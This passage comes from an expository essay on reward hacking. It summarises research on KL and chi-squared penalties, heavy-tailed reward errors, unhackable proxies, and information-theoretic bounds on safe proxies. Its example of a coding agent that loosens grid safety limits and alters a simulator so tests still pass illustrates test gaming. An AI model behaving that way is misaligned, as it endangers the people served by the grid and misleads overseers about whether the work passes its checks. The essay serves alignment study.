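However, the guarantee depends on knowing ρ very accurately. If a sample of 10,000 outputs missed the flawed one, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1. The penalty would then disappear, and the formula would imply that maximising the proxy was harmless.

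Laidlaw and colleagues tested χ² penalties in several environments. In those where actions have lasting effects, they applied the penalty to how often the policy visits each combination of state and action. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
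| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Every proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, but maximising it without a penalty was still disastrous. The glucose results show why a penalty on actions may not be enough. The proxy overweighted the cost of insulin, and a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

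These results are for the best penalty strength the team tried. A developer who couldn't observe the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way, and might do worse.

### Rare but enormous errors

In the one-in-a-million example, the flawed score is only one point above the best accurate one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies whose errors can be very large. It defines the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and calls the error heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential function as that size grows.

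Suppose the proxy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million outputs. A policy could produce them once in 1,000 outputs and otherwise behave exactly like the starting model. This would raise its average proxy reward by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.01 nats, but almost none of its outputs would be any better. With errors above a million, the same gain would require less than 0.0002 nats.

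Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t) instead, raising the average proxy reward by 10 points by making such errors more likely requires close to 10 nats, however high t is. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed.

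Their tests suggest that the reward models they examined are light-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B with the larger of the two. The scores for the Llama responses were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores, but these were so improbable that producing the best one 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

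The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of true value. This dependence matters in the one-in-a-million example, where the error is light-tailed because it never exceeds 4 points, but occurs only on a worthless output. Light tails alone don't prevent a policy from concentrating on that output.

Mutual information doesn't measure how heavy the tails are. Rescaling all scores to between 0 and 1 without changing their order makes any error bounded but leaves the mutual information unchanged. Kwa and colleagues mention this rescaling as a possible remedy but point out that it can do harm when the true reward is heavy-tailed. A system that trades shares, for instance, would lose its incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

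### Accurate proxies that teach slowly

A proxy can also be harmless but nearly useless for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how fast a policy improves under policy gradient, the family of methods that RLHF usually relies on. The learning signal depends on the reward variance, meaning how much the scores differ among the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

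(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Suppose two reward models rank the same four outputs perfectly, but one spaces its scores evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 0.003. Both have 2 bits of mutual information with the true objective and 100% pairwise accuracy. The second model's scores have about 1/110,000 of the variance, which makes the minimum training time about 48 times longer.

Developers can correct a difference of scale like this by normalising the scores. It is harder to correct a reward model that separates outputs the policy rarely produces but barely separates the likely ones. The same reward model can therefore work well for one language model and badly for another.

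For a simplified policy that adjusts the probability of each output separately, Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than one with an accuracy of at most 2 divided by the number of outputs. This is possible because a reward model with such low accuracy can still rank the best output first. With 1,000 outputs, a reward model that ranks the best one first and reverses the order of all the others orders only 0.2% of pairs correctly. If it also gives the best output a much higher score than the rest, the policy will quickly learn to produce it.

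Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the role of variance. In some cases, training on a proxy with higher variance worked better than training on the true reward. However, slow learning isn't dangerous, and low variance also slows the exploitation of the proxy's errors. The finding is a reason not to choose a reward model by accuracy or mutual information alone, but it is weaker evidence about whether the chosen model is safe.

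### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A designer might hope to avoid these problems with a proxy that is simpler than the objective but never conflicts with it. The earlier cleaning robot's proxy seemed to fit this description. It rewarded cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, although each clean room was worth 1 to the owner.

That proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic and the kitchen 90% of the time and does nothing otherwise. Its average proxy reward is 0.9 and its average true value is 1.8. If it switches to always cleaning only the bedroom, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true value falls to 1.

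A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy raises its expected return while lowering the true expected return. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if policies can randomise freely, this holds only when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or when one of the two functions gives every policy the same expected return.

The proof is easiest for policies that can choose a plan at random and stick to it. If the two functions never conflict, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Mixtures of these two form a scale from worst to best, and every other policy matches some point on the scale under each function. Suppose a policy matched the mixture with a 40% chance of the best policy under the proxy, but the one with a 60% chance under the true objective. The 50% mixture would then beat it under the proxy and lose to it under the true objective,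 so the pair would be hackable. The two points must therefore be the same for every policy, so both functions rank all policies the same way.

For a single choice among outputs, a non-constant unhackable proxy must then be a positive multiple of the true objective plus a constant, unless the objective is itself constant. Such a proxy has all H(r*) bits of information about the objective at the output level. A useful unhackable proxy therefore needs every bit, but having every bit isn't sufficient, since a reversed proxy has them all too.

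The result still holds if the robot can choose only from policies that earn nearly the highest proxy reward, or only from policies that are almost deterministic. But if the robot has a finite list of policies to choose from, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the objective.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if its conflict with the true objective is tiny or would not arise in any realistic training run. They suggest that future work should weigh each conflict by how likely an optimiser is to find it. Until then, they recommend restricting the available policies or limiting optimisation. Marklund and colleagues also consider limiting the system's capability.

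## How many bits a safe proxy would need

An unhackable proxy has to rank every policy as the true objective does, but many designers would settle for a proxy that sometimes rewards the wrong thing, as long as it doesn't lead to disaster. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the function-level information that such a proxy needs if a very capable agent maximises it. They conclude that no designer could realistically supply that many bits for a fixed objective that judges an agent by outcomes.

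### What counts as a catastrophe

In the model, an agent chooses a policy π, and the environment ρ* gives the probability ρ*(o|π) of each outcome o. An outcome can be as detailed as a record of everything the agent will observe. The true objective r* gives each outcome a reward between −1 and 1. The designer fixes the proxy r̂ without knowing the environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The agent's performance, V̂, is the resulting true reward, averaged over the possible objectives, proxies and environments.

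Marklund and colleagues compare this performance with two reference values. One is the contemporary value, V₀, which is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the objective. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.

The primordial value, V̄, is the best average true reward achievable by maximising a reward function chosen with no information about the true objective. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest, which would probably be terrible for people. The danger comes from the robot's competence, since an incompetent robot with the same reward function would change very little.

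Performance below a safety threshold V† counts as catastrophic. The threshold can lie anywhere between V₀ and V̄ + σ̄/2, which we call the uninformed term. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best uninformed reward function.

Marklund and colleagues' main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it now. The proxy rewards the agent for few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes, leaving the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer could patch either failure after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that too many failures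 are possible to rule them all out in advance.

The range for V† leaves a lot open. If V† equals V₀, performance slightly worse than the status quo is already catastrophic. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale instead. The top of the scale is the baseline value V^∅, which is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The bottom is the orthogonal value V^⊥, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution with the shortest description as a computer program, drawn independently of r*. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

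V ≤ η · V^⊥ + (1 − η) · V^∅,

so η is the share of the existing benefit that the agent destroys. A robot that knocks over a vase has an η close to 0.

An example from the computer game Minecraft illustrates the scale. A player has spent a long time building a city out of blocks. One very short program fills the world with random blocks, and another fills it with air. Neither world is likely to contain a city, so falling to the orthogonal value means losing what the player built. A malicious agent could do much worse by building the giant spider-shaped buildings this player detests, which neither program is likely to produce. The argument that every equally short program would also ruin the city is informal and depends on using an ordinary programming language.

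The paper also explains how r* can be random even when the designer has definite preferences. Before writing those preferences down, the designer doesn't know which specification would express them, and the probabilities describe that uncertainty.

### Theorem 1

Even a very capable agent can't bring about every outcome. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can produce it, and the expected attainability is the average over environments:

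p_att(o) = E[max over π of ρ*(o|π)].

Let p be the largest expected attainability of any outcome. Theorem 1 says that if V̂ ≥ V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2),

where KL(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that r* reveals nothing about which distributions over outcomes the agent can bring about.

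The KL factor is related to the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is roughly the number of safe outcomes the proxy must pick out, because the designer doesn't know in advance which ones will be attainable.

Marklund and colleagues first prove a simple case. Suppose, for example, that each outcome is safe (worth 1) with probability 1% and otherwise unsafe (worth 0), and that each is attainable with probability 1/L. Suppose also that 60% of policies lead to safe outcomes. An uninformed policy is then worth 0.6 on average, while maximising an uninformed reward is worth 0.01, the same as a randomly drawn outcome. The proof has five steps.

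1. Deal the outcomes at random into L lists, then draw one list at random and call its outcomes attainable. Each outcome is still attainable with probability 1/L, independently of the others.
2. The agent chooses the outcome with the highest proxy score on the attainable list. Let vᵢ be the probability that the top outcome on list i is safe. V̂ is the average of vᵢ over all L lists, so the proxy can't do well by having a safe outcome at the top of just a few.
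3. Once the lists are known, the proxy determines the L top outcomes. By the data-processing inequality, it carries at least as many bits about r* as they do. No outcome appears on two lists, and the rewards are independent, so the bits for the separate lists add up.
4. A top outcome chosen without any information about r* is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to vᵢ takes at least KL(vᵢ ‖ 0.01) bits, which is 6.64 bits for a top outcome that is certainly safe and 2.33 bits for one that is safe half the time.
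5. KL divergence is convex, so for a given average V̂, the total is smallest when every list has the same vᵢ. The proxy therefore needs at least L · KL(V̂ ‖ 0.01) bits. If V̂ is at least V†, this is at least L · KL(V† ‖ 0.01).

The general proof replaces the lists with a ranking. It recalibrates the proxy by replacing each outcome's score with the expected true reward given the proxy. This adds no information and can't lower the agent's performance. If p is one in a million, the agent can't produce any outcome more often than that on average, so its performance can't exceed the average true reward of the proxy's top million outcomes. Those outcomes must then be good on average, and each improvement over an uninformed choice requires bits of information. The σ̄/2 term appears because rewards can be negative. The proof counts negative rewards as 0, and the resulting average is at most V̄ +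 σ̄/2.

### What the bound comes to

Take a threshold of 0.5, an uninformed term of 0.01 and a largest attainability of one in a million. The KL factor is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.33 bits.

The bound is then 2.33 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, roughly the size of a short novel in plain text. If preference data were the only source, reaching it would take at least 12 million comparisons from a judge who is right 75% of the time. That would be expensive but possible, and pretraining might supply some of the bits.

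The bound also limits how safe the agent's outcome can be with a smaller data set. In the simple case with a million lists, 100,000 such comparisons carry at most 18,900 bits, or 0.019 bits per list. The outcome could then be safe at most about 3% of the time, compared with 1% for an arbitrary reward and 60% for an uninformed policy.

Halving the attainability doubles the bound, but the KL factor grows only logarithmically as the uninformed term u shrinks. At a threshold of 0.5, the KL factor is close to ½ log₂(1/u) − 1.

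| Uninformed term | KL factor | Bound if p is one in a million | Bound if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.33 bits | 0.3 megabytes | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 10^(−6) | 8.97 bits | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 10^(−12) | 18.9 bits | 2.4 megabytes | 2.4 gigabytes |
| 10^(−100) | 165 bits | 21 megabytes | 21 gigabytes |

The bound also depends on the threshold. Suppose the baseline value is 0.6 and the orthogonal value is 0. A threshold of 0.5 allows the agent to destroy a sixth of the existing benefit. If the designer will accept losing up to nine-tenths of it, the threshold falls to 0.06. With an uninformed term of 0.01, the KL factor drops from 2.33 to 0.085 bits, and the bound at one in a million drops to about 11 kilobytes.

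Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. Its outcomes are complete records of future prompts, data and logs, and they estimate that specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular record is unlikely to be attainable, so a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of them, which would take millions or billions of terabytes. They call this prohibitive.

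Theorem 1 gives such a figure only if the inputs are extreme. For the KL factor alone to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the uninformed term would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion). The estimate seems to conflate the length of a record with the information about r* needed to choose a safe one. If one record in 10^100 were safe, choosing a safe record would take 332 bits of information about r*, regardless of the record's length.

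Nearly every possible string of characters is gibberish, which could make safe records that rare. But nearly every designer would find gibberish worthless, so ruling it out requires little information about what this designer wants. The theorem leaves this out because it assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be good before the designer says anything.

### Independent rewards

This assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose the record of an outcome includes a thousand fair coin flips that the agent can't influence. No exact record then has an attainability above 2^(−1000), and the bound exceeds 10^300 bits. But the designer doesn't care about the flips, so a proxy could ignore them. The bound is so large only because the theorem treats the values of two records that differ in one flip as unrelated.

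Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, everyone knows the grouping in advance, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but p is now the largest expected attainability of a cell. Marklund and colleagues call this an extreme version of generalisation and leave other forms to future work.

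They argue that even perfect generalisation within cells is unlikely to help much. Suppose each policy leads to one definite outcome, and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. Then the cell is exactly as attainable as each outcome in it, so a plan that needed a million safe outcomes before now needs a million safe cells.

The coin flips show how this reply can fail. Only one sequence of flips occurs in any one environment, so the records in a cell aren't all attainable together. For a more moderate example, suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million. At least one is attainable 63% of the time. If other cells are no more attainable than this one, the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7 bits. Real outcomes presumably lie between these cases, but nobody has measured where.

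Preferences may also have structure that no grouping into independent cells captures. Suppose the designer's reward is a weighted sum of 100 known features, and 10 bits are enough to specify each weight. Then 1,000 bits specify the objective perfectly, so H(r*) is at most 1,000 bits. Mutual information can't exceed H(r*), so a bound of millions of bits can't apply to this designer, however unlikely each outcome is. The disagreement is largely about how far human preferences can be compressed. Marklund and colleagues start from the view that these preferences are too complex to codify. That is plausible, but it doesn't imply that the rewards of different outcomes are unrelated.

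The other assumption, that r* carries no information about what is attainable, is also questionable. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues point out that people want oxygen and that the Earth has oxygen, because people evolved there. They are describing the state of the world rather than what a superintelligent agent could attain, and such an agent might be able to bring about so many other worlds that this match would hardly matter.

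### Rewards on outcomes only

The theorem covers rewards that depend only on outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues call consequentialist. They call an objective deontological if it scores the agent's actions directly, as imitation training does.

In the simple case, this difference removes the requirement. Suppose the proxy rewards the agent for following whichever policy comes first on a list. The proxy carries 0 bits about r*, but 60% of policies are safe, so V̂ is 0.6, which exceeds the threshold. However, the agent gains nothing over the contemporary value. To do better this way, the designer has to know which actions are good.

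The two kinds of objective also overlap, because a detailed log records the agent's actions as well as their results. An outcome reward could favour logs in which the agent shuts itself down and the grid keeps running as before. If those logs form a cell that the agent can reach in almost every environment, the attainability is close to 1 and the bound is only 2.33 bits. However, a capable agent might find a way to produce such a log without shutting down.

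### A reward fixed in advance

The largest factor in the bound comes from fixing the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. If the designer could wait until then, the proxy would need to rank a good outcome first on only one list. In the simple case, that would take at least 2.33 bits instead of 2.33 million, or at least 13 comparisons from the 75% judge instead of 12 million.

Marklund and colleagues accept this limitation. They propose that the agent could ask questions as it acts, and could also learn from the designer's feedback on its behaviour and from the environment. For instance, a half-built city in Minecraft is evidence of what its builder wants.

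The designer would answer only the questions that came up, so a thousand unrelated situations like the one above would require at least 2,330 bits. But the designer would have to judge each plan before it did any damage, and a capable agent might influence the answers. Theorem 1 doesn't cover either problem, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual learning would prevent a catastrophe.

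### Enough bits, but the wrong ones

Meeting the bound in Theorem 1 is necessary for a proxy to reach the threshold if the assumptions hold, but a proxy that exceeds the bound may still be catastrophic. In the simple case, a proxy could carry ten million bits about outcomes far down each list and still rank an unsafe outcome first on every list. The reversed objective is again the extreme case.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate a proxy must be for its accuracy alone to rule out catastrophe. In their finite model, people and the agent each give every state of the world a value between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that the two values differ in at most a fraction β of states. A proxy is catastrophic if unlimited optimisation always drives the average true value down to that of the worst state.

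If people value no state at exactly 1, the value of a perfect state, then some catastrophic proxy with a single error passes the test whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches, and the four possible settings are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 to people, where the last makes two trains crash. A proxy that agrees on the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1 is wrong about only one setting, yet it carries all 2 bits of output-level information if the settings are equally common. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one error among them can still be catastrophic.

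The result is more hopeful if people consider many states perfect and value the rest at two or more different levels. A catastrophic proxy then has to undervalue every perfect state and overvalue one of the worst. If 100 out of 1,000 states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about at least 101 states, so any β below 10.1% rules it out. In a second model, where the states form a continuum and small differences in value don't count as errors, Cross and colleagues find that no test of this kind is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic proxy.

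These statements describe which proxies can pass a test, not which ones training is likely to produce. A training method might almost never make the one error that matters. Even so, they show how much the two requirements can differ. The best possible proxy might be safe with relatively few bits, while an accuracy test may have to require a perfect copy of the objective to exclude every catastrophic proxy.

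### Limiting the agent

Both results concern an agent that maximises without restraint. Cross and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% multiplies any action's starting probability by at most 100, so an action that started at one in a million rises to at most one in 10,000.

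The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* responds to the pessimism of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that developers don't need to build AI systems with long-term consequentialist goals that people would be happy to see optimised extremely hard, and it finds the concern less worrying at intermediate levels of capability. This objection also applies to Theorem 1. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that systems with frozen parameters don't explicitly maximise a reward once deployed. Some researchers worry that such systems may behave as if they did, and Marklund and colleagues leave the conditions under which they are safe to future work.

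Theorem 3, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, shows that a weak proxy can still help a constrained agent. Let P₀ choose at random among the best uninformed policies. The constrained agent uses the distribution P that maximises

λ · E[r̂] − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. This is the RLHF objective with λ = 1/β, where β is the price of drifting from the reference. The theorem says that for any number of bits K above 0, however small, there is a proxy with at most K bits and a value of λ at which the agent does better than V₀. The only condition is that some of the policies in P₀ sometimes turn out better than others.

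The proof uses a proxy r̂ = k · r* + noise, where the noise is independent of r*. With a smaller k, the proxy carries fewer bits about r*. As λ rises from 0, the average true value initially rises at k times the variance in true value among the policies in P₀. For example, suppose there are 1,000 policies, each leading to its own outcome, and each outcome is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. If k = 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the proxy carries at most 0.018 bits about the whole objective. At λ = 0.1, the average true value rises from 0.5 to about 0.50025.

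The gain is positive but tiny, and the theorem doesn't establish how far a designer can raise λ before performance falls. It guarantees only that a helpful proxy exists. The proxy in the proof has independent errors, which doesn't seem to be true of reward models tested under optimisation.
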